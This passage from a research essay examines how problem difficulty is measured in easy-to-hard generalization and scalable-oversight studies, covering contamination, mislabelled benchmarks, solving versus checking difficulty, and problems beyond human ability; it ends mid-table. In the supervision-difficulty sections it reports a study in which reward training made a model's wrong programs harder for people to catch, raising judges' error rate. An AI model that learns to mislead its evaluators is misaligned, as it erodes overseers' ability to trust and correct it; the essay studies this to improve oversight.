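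Contamination could also explain why Kordi and colleagues saw more generalization on GSM8K in Qwen2.5 models than in Llama models, but so could many other differences between the models, and nobody has tested this explanation. Kordi and colleagues say they can't rule out that their models had seen the test questions, as do Hase and colleagues.

The effect on SGR depends on when the model recalls the answers. Suppose that on unseen hard questions the zero-shot, easy-trained and hard-trained accuracies are 30%, 40% and 50%, so SGR is 50%. Then suppose the model has memorised 40% of the test questions:

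- If it recalls them in every condition, the accuracies rise to 58%, 64% and 70%. SGR is still 50%.
- If it recalls them only when the prompt contains examples, the zero-shot accuracy stays at 30% while the others rise to 64% and 70%. SGR jumps to 34/40, or 85%.

Recall of training data may have affected the results on StrategyQA. With examples in the prompt, Qwen-72B got about 85% of the hard questions right, while Llama-2-70b and Mixtral stayed below 70%. Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on StrategyQA questions with written-out reasoning. Easy and hard examples worked equally well for Qwen, as one would expect if either kind were enough to trigger recall.

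Wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation, because a model is unlikely to reach a wrong answer by good reasoning. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' responses during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the answers their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider contamination a plausible cause, but the developers may also have tuned the model to suit these benchmarks, and its answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

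### Remedies and their costs

**Matching on length and topic.** A researcher pairs each hard training question with an easy one of similar length from the same subject. This sacrifices little data when the training sets are small, as in the MMLU experiment of Hase and colleagues, but much more when a study trains on whole difficulty groups. If question length is normally distributed in two groups of equal size, and the hard questions are longer by one standard deviation on average, at most 62% of them have an easy partner of the same length. The unmatched hard questions are mostly the longest ones. Matching can also remove real differences in difficulty, since some questions are long because they need more steps.

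**Splitting within a topic.** Training on high-school physics and testing on college physics removes the shift between subjects, but the two courses still cover different material. Splitting the 603 college questions into five such comparisons would leave about 120 test questions in each, raising the standard error at 50% accuracy from 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points. Averaging the five results recovers most of the lost precision. Removing the remaining difference in material requires a difficulty score for each question within a narrow topic, which school grade levels don't provide.

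**Regression.** Instead of discarding questions, a researcher can estimate the effect of each difference between the training and test sets:

gain = a + b₁ × difficulty gap + b₂ × length gap + b₃ × topic difference

If b₁ is still clearly negative with the other terms included, length and topic don't fully explain why generalization weakens as the difficulty gap grows. Two or three splits aren't enough for this analysis, because each training set supplies only a few data points. Kordi and colleagues' design is better suited because its ten groups give 90 pairs of training and test sets for each model and dataset. They have published their data, so the analysis would need little computing. Its main weakness is that it relies on assumptions, such as straight-line effects. It also can't separate the effects of differences that nearly always occur together. If the difficulty gap and the length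 gap correlate at 0.9, the standard error of b₁ is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

The main expense in re-labelling is experts' time. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews (six for each of 138 problems), and the SWE-Bench Pro audit took 1,430 for 286 tasks. Vendrow and colleagues saved effort by reading only the questions where at least one of several leading models disagreed with the answer key, but this misses errors where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

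Land and Bikel use item response theory to narrow the search for mislabelled questions further. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to match the answer key on a hard but correctly labelled question, and less likely to match it on a mislabelled one. For each question, the method fits one curve in which the chance of matching the key approaches 100% as ability rises and another in which it approaches zero, and it flags the question if the second fits better. Using the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, they found that 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure. However, these percentages rely mostly on GPT-5.4's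 verdicts about which labels were wrong, not on human experts.

Neither method works well on questions that are too hard for every model, because strong models do no better on them than weak ones. Checking only failed questions also makes the correction one-sided, since it misses wrong solutions that passed a lax test. An audit should therefore include a random sample of questions that models passed, and cover both the easy and hard sets.

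**Fresh test items.** Hase and colleagues recommend test sets that are private or that were released after the model's pretraining data was collected. New arithmetic problems are easy to make, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* includes a program that generates calculations of any length. In other subjects, people have to write the questions, which takes a lot of experts' time if the questions are hard. Keeping the questions private also stops other researchers from checking them, and a model's developer may still have access. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. New questions also need new difficulty estimates and can contain many labelling errors, as the FrontierMath corrections show.

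## Difficulty of solving against difficulty of checking

Most easy/hard splits have a more basic problem, even when their answer keys are clean and lengths are matched. People supervise a model either by labelling problems or by judging the answers it proposes, but nearly all the measures covered so far concern how hard a problem is to solve. Even Hase and colleagues, who define difficulty by people's ability to label an item correctly, mostly use measures of how hard the item is to answer.

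### Four cases

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to produce** | The sum of two three-digit numbers | A plausible factual essay |
| **Hard to produce** | A sudoku solution, the factors of a number, a formal proof | A long informal proof, a forecast |

Short sums are easy to solve and to check, because checking a sum means doing it again. Checking therefore gets harder as the sum does. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them.

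Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check them is quick. A person who can check an answer can in principle also find one, by testing candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore attributes the gap between solving and checking to the effort this search takes. Language models face the same gap. *MathConstraint* (2026) gave leading models combinatorial puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly, and without tools they solved an average of 42% of the harder set.

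Formal proofs are a less clear-cut example. A program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, but it can't tell whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined a collection of machine-checked proofs totalling 20.6 MB. The statements that people still had to read came to only 55.6 KB, but they contained 218 specially written definitions. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing over whether one of the formalizations had the intended meaning.

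An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei also gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose but years to test.

Long informal proofs are hard to write and hard to check. In the First Proof project, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof that AI systems wrote for research problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of these proofs, 13 of which were flawed. Referees are also scarce. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes another AI system for open problems, reports that 6 of the 27 proofs the system wrote for researchers had not yet received feedback. Forecasts are hard to check because the outcome is not yet known. For example, nobody can confirm a five-year unemployment forecast today, but anyone will be able to look up the rate once the five years have passed.

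### Defining supervision difficulty

*Supervision difficulty* is a judge's error rate and cost on an item at a fixed budget, such as ten minutes. It depends on which of three jobs the judge has:

- **Labelling from scratch** means producing the answer, so it is as hard as solving the problem.
- **Judging one answer** means accepting or rejecting an answer that someone else proposes.
- **Choosing between two answers** means picking the better one. This can be easy if one of them contains an obvious mistake, but the choice doesn't show whether the better answer is right.

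Experts are estimated to be at most 72% accurate on GPQA, and Hase and colleagues cite error rates of up to 40% on sufficiently specialised physics problems for people who have PhDs or are studying for them. Both figures are for labelling problems from scratch. They don't show how often the same experts would notice a mistake in a worked answer, which could be easier or, if the argument is persuasive, harder.

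When judging one answer, a person can wrongly accept a bad answer or wrongly reject a good one. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and a judge accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt)

Problems that are hard for a model can produce bad training labels even if they are no harder to check. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 10% of the time, 80% of the answers accepted by the same judge are wrong.

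### Two rankings of the same items

The table gives invented times for a mathematics graduate to produce an answer to each of six tasks and to check someone else's.

| Task | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| Explain why a shop's sales fell last month | 10 minutes | 2 days |
| Write a short essay on a little-known engineer | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
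| Solve a hard sudoku | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Split an eight-digit number into two four-digit factors | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| Prove an olympiad theorem | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

The three tasks that take the least time to produce an answer for are the sum, the sales explanation and the essay. The sum, the factors and the sudoku take the least time to check. Only the sum is in both sets, and the rank correlation between production time and checking time is 0.03.

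A study that split these tasks by solving time would train its model on essays and sales explanations, whose labels are the least trustworthy of the six. It would also treat the sudoku and the factoring problem as too hard to supervise, even though a person could check a proposed answer in two minutes. But checking only helps if someone proposes a right answer. If the model never finds the factors, the judge can only reject its attempts, and a developer who needs a worked answer for training still has to pay someone for two hours of work.

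### Verifier's law

In his essay, Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to this training have objective answers that a program can check within seconds, with little noise and for many attempts at once, and their solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

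His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from this evidence how much verifiability contributed to AI systems' success on benchmarks.

Some tasks are also harder to verify than they look. A layperson can see whether photos load on a website like Instagram, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will fail under heavy traffic. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works properly therefore holds only for what the user can see. Checks by people with programming experience can be shallow too. In a pilot study reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students with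 such experience wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they judged, while the dataset's own tests averaged 34 per problem.

Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and running a program against good tests is much quicker than reading its code. The hard items in easy-to-hard studies come with such keys, so experimenters can check them easily. The scores don't measure how hard it would be for a supervisor to check the answers without the key.

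### Do solving and checking move together?

Defenders of the usual measures can reply that problems that are hard to solve are usually also hard to check, so solving difficulty is a good enough substitute for checking difficulty. The best evidence for this comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The study measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average pass rate and divided the problems into quarters by difficulty.

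As problems got harder to solve, the judges accepted fewer of the right answers. One reason is that the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In the hard group, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. However, difficulty had no clear relation to the judges' ability to reject wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous error in oversight.

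Whether a verifier caught a mistake depended more on which model wrote the answer than on how hard the problem was. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A difficulty measure based only on the problem can't capture this effect.

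Zhou and colleagues also found that models better at solving problems are generally better at checking answers. This correlation is across models rather than problems, so it doesn't imply that harder problems are harder to check. It was above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects, better solvers were hardly better at checking. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so checking accuracy has probably risen since.

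People also find solutions to hard problems hard to judge, at least in programming. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an experiment in which contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running them. To make this choice challenging, the researchers had to use problems that ChatGPT solved only after many attempts. Model-written critiques didn't help the contractors much.

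Longer answers give a judge more to check, which is another reason why solving and checking get harder together. In *OSReward* (2026), AI judges decided whether a model had completed a task on a computer. On runs longer than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs they approved rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, so they couldn't confirm that all the earlier steps had gone well. Showing them more of the run would remove some of this difficulty.

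The evidence on how reliably AI systems check proofs is mixed. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 600 proofs in six subjects. The annotators rejected 8.7% of the proofs the judge had accepted and accepted 18.1% of those it had rejected. Both kinds of error tended to be more common in subjects where fewer proofs were correct, such as differential geometry, but the differences between subjects are within the margins of error. In *QED* (2026), domain experts accepted all 17 research proofs that the AI verifier had passed, so an AI system can check answers to some research problems fairly reliably. With only 17 proofs, though, as many as 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts could still be wrong, and the result doesn't show how many good proofs it rejected.

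### Is checking easier than solving?

Some methods, including Sun and colleagues' evaluators trained on easy problems, depend on checking being easier than solving, whether or not the two difficulties are correlated. Two studies seem to support this assumption, but both use a standard that is easy to meet.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well the same model generated, discriminated between and criticized answers. They measured generation by the average quality of the model's answers. To measure discrimination, they had the model write two answers and keep the one it judged less likely to be flawed. To measure criticism, they had it critique each answer, and they kept the answer with the less serious valid criticism. Both methods of choosing beat the average answer, except when the model couldn't do the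 task at all. But any judge slightly better than chance would also beat the average when choosing between two answers, so the improvement doesn't show that judging is easier than answering.

Saunders and colleagues found that on summaries and 3-SAT puzzles, their model was better at discrimination (telling which answer was flawed) than at criticism (pointing out a flaw that someone else could confirm). On six-digit sums and a reading test, the reverse was true. A flaw that the model detects but can't explain is of limited use to a human supervisor. They also warn that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. Someone judging a plan to solve climate change, for example, may need answers to economic questions that are just as complex.

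The other study, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), collected 80 recent problems from olympiads and similar contests, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs, and paid mathematicians to mark every step. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. Each model then judged its own proofs. On nearly every problem, the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly.

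If a model writes a ten-step proof and four steps are right, its solving score is 40%. A judge that accepts every step also scores 40%, because it is right about those four, so a judge beats the solving score whenever it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Even a judge that tosses a coin scores 50% on average. The result is evidence that the models can detect some of their own errors, but it can't establish that checking a proof is easier than writing one.

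Checking such proofs seems to take people a long time. Marking the dataset's 1,860 steps in 200 proofs took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per proof, even though the annotators had the official solutions. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of the dataset's sources, have an average of 90 minutes to solve each problem. The 500 hours include three rounds of review, so a single check took less time, but it would also have been less reliable.

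AI judges differed widely in accuracy on the same steps. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right steps and on wrong ones, was 86.5% for GPT-5 and 56.2% for GPT-4.1. The weaker judges failed mainly by accepting almost every step. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found, however, that the best inexpensive models did as well as leading ones at passing or failing proofs, for 1% to 10% of the cost.

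Within one kind of problem, difficulty of solving is a reasonable substitute for difficulty of checking, especially for multiple-choice questions, where judging an option is close to answering the question. Much of the data in easy-to-hard studies is of this kind. Difficulty of solving is a poor substitute across different kinds of work, so a model's success on hard exam questions is weak evidence of whether people could supervise its essays, software or research.

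### Measuring supervision difficulty directly

The direct way to measure difficulty of checking is to give several people the same answer, limit their time, and compare their verdicts with a trusted answer. In the study by Wen and colleagues, which is a useful template, judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to assess a program. The trusted answers came from people without a time limit and from the programs' full test sets. Nobody judged the same question twice, since a second look would have been easier.

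Supervision difficulty also depends on which model produced the answers. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after it was trained with rewards for answers likely to win approval. On the programming questions, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although the model had barely improved at the task. Researchers should therefore measure supervision difficulty on answers from the model they plan to supervise, and measure it again after training.

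Ranking individual items this way would take many judges. If the true error rate on an answer is 30%, five judgements estimate it with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Comparing groups of items is more practical. A study of 300 items, with one right and one wrong answer per item, five judges per answer and a ten-minute limit per judgement, would take up to 500 hours of judging time. Researchers should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, along with how long the judges took. Repeating part of the study with a longer limit would show which errors more time can fix.

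AI judges cost less, but one careful judgement is better than several quick ones. Pandit and colleagues found that letting the small model gpt-oss-20B reason for longer improved its judgements a lot, while a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements was hardly better than a single one.

Without trusted answers, repeated judgements measure only agreement, though agreement is still informative. In the study of 600 proofs, the AI judge voted eight times on each proof. People accepted 91% of the proofs that passed all eight votes, but only 68% of those that passed seven. But 7.5% of the unanimously approved proofs contained a substantive error, which more votes from the same judge would probably not reveal.

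## Difficulty above human ability

Measuring supervision difficulty requires trusted answers, which nobody has for some problems. These problems motivate easy-to-hard studies, but the usual measures of difficulty work worst on them.

### Where the usual measures stop

A difficulty scale based on school grades ends at the doctorate. Experts can rate a problem that they can't solve, but they have to guess what a solution would involve. Reasoning steps are counted from a written solution, so they can't be counted for an unsolved problem. Completion time can't be measured if nobody finishes, and even METR's longest tasks take people only about 30 hours.

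Item response theory (IRT) can give any item a number, but the number means little if every solver fails. In the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of that result and its slope are:

ln L(b) = −Σ ln(1 + e^(θⱼ − b))

slope = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(b − θⱼ))

Here θⱼ is the ability of solver j, b is the item's difficulty, and Σ sums over all solvers. Each term of the slope is one solver's predicted chance of success, which is always above zero, so raising b always improves the fit to the failures. The best estimate of b is therefore infinite.

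Bayesian software gives a finite difficulty estimate for an item that no one solved, but the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose ten solvers with an ability of 0 all fail, and the prior for the difficulty b is a bell curve centred on 0. The most probable difficulty is 1.6 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 3.3 if it has a standard deviation of 3. Two items that the same solvers all failed also get the same estimate, even if one was slightly too hard for them and the other was far too hard. The 4PL model can even put such items in the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the cybersecurity challenges that no model had solved.

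### Three human ceilings

The *human ceiling* is the level of difficulty above which no person solves a problem with any realistic effort. Its height depends on whose effort counts:

- One person in a sitting. A problem is above this ceiling if a capable person can't solve it in an afternoon. Most labeling work has a budget of about this size.
- A team over years. Conjectures that specialists have worked on for decades without success are above this ceiling, at least for now.
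- Anyone ever. Some problems may have no solution that a person could find. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that a conjecture could be independent of the axioms a proof may use, in which case nobody can prove or disprove it from them.

Nobody can observe the third ceiling, the limit of what humans could ever solve, because a problem that nobody has solved so far might be solved next year. The first ceiling, what a person can solve in an afternoon, is easy to observe but is a poor guide to the others, since a typical research theorem takes far more than an afternoon to prove and yet someone has proved it.

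A problem labeled "no person solved it" may have been tried by only a few people. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses Dutch word puzzles in which three clues describe different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to "advocaat", which is a coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch for "lawyer". Nine native speakers tried the 200 test puzzles, with three of them answering each one. All three failed on 43 of the puzzles.

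GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of those 43 puzzles, averaged over six orders of the clues. GPT-4o, from November 2024, solved 31.8%, and the weakest model solved 2.7%. If GPT-5.6 Sol can solve most of the puzzles that GPT-4o can, then GPT-4o could solve about a third of the 43, only GPT-5.6 Sol could solve another two fifths, and neither could solve the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 open conjectures in research mathematics that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it, although those also had a human solve rate of zero.

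Three failures are weak evidence that a puzzle is beyond human ability, though. If one Dutch speaker in five can solve a puzzle, three speakers chosen at random will all miss it about half the time. Some of the 43 puzzles are probably hard but solvable by many people.

Researchers have used five approaches to try to define difficulty when there are no human results to base it on. The first two use problems with known answers and treat them as if humans couldn't solve them.

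### Letting a weaker supervisor stand in for people

An experimenter can set the threshold for difficulty below human ability by replacing capable people with a weaker supervisor. A problem then counts as hard if that supervisor fails to solve it. Burns and colleagues did this in their weak-to-strong experiments, where small language models supervised larger ones.

*Sandwiching* studies apply the same idea to people. The model's ability lies between that of the people supervising it and that of the experts who score the outcome. For example, people without medical training might supervise a model that answers medical questions, and doctors would mark its answers. A time limit can also create this gap in ability, as it did for the judges in the study by Wen and colleagues.

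This approach assumes that a weak model supervising a strong one is comparable to people supervising a model that surpasses them. The assumption could fail because different supervisors make different mistakes. A strong model can largely ignore random errors in its labels, but it can learn a consistent misconception from them. Experiments with a small supervisor whose errors are mostly random would then overestimate how well a strong model would learn from people who share a misconception.

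The strong model in these experiments was also trained on a lot of text by people who can solve the test problems. No such text exists for problems that no human can solve, so a weak supervisor may bring out an ability more easily in the experiments than it would on those problems.

Researchers can test part of the assumption by repeating the experiment with supervisors of increasing ability. If the strong model's results change smoothly with the gap in ability between it and its supervisor, extrapolating to human supervisors is more reasonable than if the results vary erratically.

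### Building a problem around its answer

A problem can be too hard for anyone to solve and still have a known answer if its author started with the answer, which is then called a *planted solution*. For example, a computer can find two 300-digit prime numbers and multiply them in seconds, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. The author can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of digits, and people can solve the smallest cases by hand.

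Constructing problems around a planted answer assumes that larger problems are harder, which isn't true of every puzzle, and that the answer leaves no trace in the problem. The second assumption can fail in random 3-SAT, where a researcher plants a solution by picking a hidden value for each variable, generating random clauses, and discarding those that the hidden values don't satisfy.

Each clause names a value for each of three variables, so there are eight possible patterns of matches and mismatches with the hidden values. The pattern with three mismatches is discarded, which leaves seven. Any given variable matches its hidden value in four of these, so a clause names that value with probability 4/7, or about 57%.

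Near the hardest ratio of 4.3 clauses per variable, a typical variable appears in about 13 clauses. Choosing the value that appears most often in those clauses recovers the variable's hidden value about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A solver that counts these appearances therefore gets a head start that it wouldn't have on an ordinary random instance of the same size.

Discarding clauses with three matches as well restores the balance, because each variable then matches in three of the six remaining patterns. But subtler traces remain. For any two named values, for instance, exactly one matches in four of the six patterns. An author should therefore test a planted family against solvers designed to exploit such traces before calling its large instances hard.

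### Chess positions and engine search

Chess programs, called engines, have played better than any person for many years, so chess has positions above the first ceiling and often the second. There are two ways to grade these positions.

The first uses search depth, the number of moves an engine looks ahead, counting each player's move separately. A position's difficulty is the smallest depth at which the engine chooses the right move and keeps choosing it at every greater depth. If the engine chooses to capture a pawn at depths 1 to 13 and chooses the correct move, a rook sacrifice, from depth 14 onwards, the position has difficulty 14.

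The second uses engine strength. A researcher gives the position to engines with different Elo ratings and finds the rating at which an engine has a 50% chance of choosing the right move. This is the Rasch model again, with engines as the solvers.

Both methods require knowing the right move. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, programs have worked backwards from checkmate and stored the exact result of every position. In some of these positions the shortest forced win takes more than 500 moves, more than anyone could work out at the board. With more pieces, the reference is usually the move the strongest available engine chooses after a long search. If that engine chooses the wrong move, a weaker engine that finds the best one is marked wrong.

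Engines also skip different branches, so depth 20 in one isn't comparable to depth 20 in another. Some positions that are hard for a search program are easy for a person. In a *fortress*, the defender has fewer pieces but the attacker can't break through. A strong player may see this from the locked structure, while an engine can search a long way and still report an advantage for the attacker.

Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so they don't automatically continue the human scale. Human and engine ratings are comparable only if enough games connect the two groups of players, as with ratings from two different websites.

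### Open problems

Unsolved problems are the most direct way to study difficulty above human ability, but they have no answer key. One solution is to choose problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems of this kind. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format. Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a formal proof in Lean, which a program can check.

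One benchmark consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting from 652 that were open in August 2026. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four models solved none.

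Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five of the conjectures at least once across all runs, including the first.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

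Problems that are equally hard by any measure based on human success thus range from reliably solvable for $300 to out of reach. The table isn't a proper difficulty scale, because the budgets and setup varied. Three failures also rule out only success rates above 63%, so some of the 56 problems may be no harder for GPT-6 Astra than problem 548.

Difficulty on this benchmark includes the difficulty of writing the proof in Lean, which can be enormous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved with an 18-page proof. Writing that proof in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized.

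Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reported that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. If solutions by AI count as well as those by people, a quarter of a set chosen for its difficulty no longer counted as above human ability after less than three months.

### Why years open is a poor measure

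The number of years a problem has been open is an obvious but imperfect measure of its difficulty. Erdős Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Adamczewski and Bloom believe it was the oldest Erdős problem still open. GPT-6 Astra disproved it, while all attempts on dozens of newer conjectures failed.

The year a problem was proposed can be a misleading guide to how long it stayed open. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists problems that researchers reported as fully resolved with substantial use of AI, ordered by year of proposal. The first entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, from 1913. Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so it was open for 35 years, not 113.

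A problem can also stay open because hardly anyone has tried it. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few, such as the 18-page result, which answered a famous question.

Some problems labeled "open" have already been solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 conjectures with this label and reported 13 successes, which included both new solutions and old ones it found in the literature.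 *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, dropped one problem after a second review because its answer was already in print.

Counting serious attempts is better than counting years. If attempts are independent, n failures put the same one-sided 95% bound on an attempt's chance of success, p, as they do on a model's pass rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem. Their estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100.

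| Serious attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

After four mathematicians have failed to solve a problem, the next one could therefore still have an even chance of solving it. The bounds for 50 and 100 attempts are too low if the mathematicians all tried similar methods, because their failures then aren't independent. Mathematicians also choose what to work on, so a problem that looks hopeless may get few attempts.

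The contributors to that benchmark also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. This extends human completion time to problems that nobody has solved. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range still carries some information.

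Some of these problems may be unsolvable as stated, because the object a contributor asks for doesn't exist or is too large for the checking program to handle. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable in this sense. Adamczewski and Bloom's own format reduces this risk because a model can also succeed by disproving the conjecture.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and kept 500. Each question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and meet its site's thresholds for views and votes. They then removed questions if a language model rated GPT-4o's answer as probably correct or rated the question as one that experts could probably answer.

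These filters select for interest and age, but neither measures how much effort people have put into answering a question. If one viewer in a thousand makes a serious attempt, a question with 2,000 views has had two serious attempts. The filtering model estimated that experts had, on average, a 32% chance of solving the questions that passed its screening, so many are probably below the second ceiling. A question that asks for the title of a half-remembered science fiction novel, for example, may be unanswered only because nobody who knows the book has seen the question.

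The best model's answers passed the study's automatic checks on 15% of the questions, but passing was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Across all the models tested, 144 questions had an answer that passed. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of these questions and accepted an answer to 10. The models often cited references that don't exist, which the automatic checks did not detect.

### Extending a human scale with AI solvers

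The last approach keeps one scale and extends it with stronger solvers. People and AI models both attempt items in the human range, and the AI models also attempt items that nobody has solved. Psychometricians call this *linking*.

Suppose a group of items has a difficulty of 2 on the Rasch scale, based on people's results. An AI model solves 90% of them, so its ability is 2 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 4.2. It then solves 30% of a second group of items, which are all as hard as each other and which no person has solved. Their difficulty is 4.2 + ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 5.0. A person with an ability of 2 should have about a 4.5% chance of solving each of them.

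That last figure can be tested. Three people with an ability of 2 would all fail such an item 87% of the time, but if 200 people with that ability tried it, about nine should succeed. Researchers can therefore check a link just above the observed human range, but not much further up.

For the units to carry over, several things must hold:

- People and AI models must find the same items hard, at least in the range where both succeed sometimes. Kordi and colleagues found only weak correlations between human labels and difficulty for models, although those labels weren't based on people's results.
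- One unit must mean the same for both. If a step that halves people's odds of success cuts a model's odds to a quarter, the two scales have different units, and the researcher has to estimate a conversion factor.
- The conversion must stay the same above the human range, where nobody can measure it.
- A single ability must explain the model's successes on both kinds of item. A model that solves the hard items by recalling papers, and the easier ones by reasoning, breaks the link.
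- At least one solver must succeed sometimes. If all of them fail, the estimate is infinite again, so linking raises the ceiling without removing it.

The Dutch puzzles allow a rough check of the second condition. Under the Rasch model, the difference in log-odds between two equally uniform groups of items should be the same for every solver. The last column shows this difference for four models.

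| Model | Puzzles no person solved | Puzzles all three people solved | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.5% | 8.2% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 55.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 78.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 95.3% | 2.0 |

The two strongest models give nearly the same gap, while a link through Mistral would make it less than half as wide. With only 43 and 57 puzzles in the groups, each difference has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1, so chance could explain the disagreement. Using such a link in a study would require several hundred items that people solve some of the time.

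The third condition is the most doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the flat stretch in METR's data, see no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty for models to stay nearly linear for tasks longer than the current ones. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work. A conversion that holds for software tasks of up to 30 hours could therefore fail for longer projects or for other kinds of work.

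### The five approaches compared

| Approach | Is the answer known? | Is the scale continuous with human measures? | Does it capture difficulty of checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
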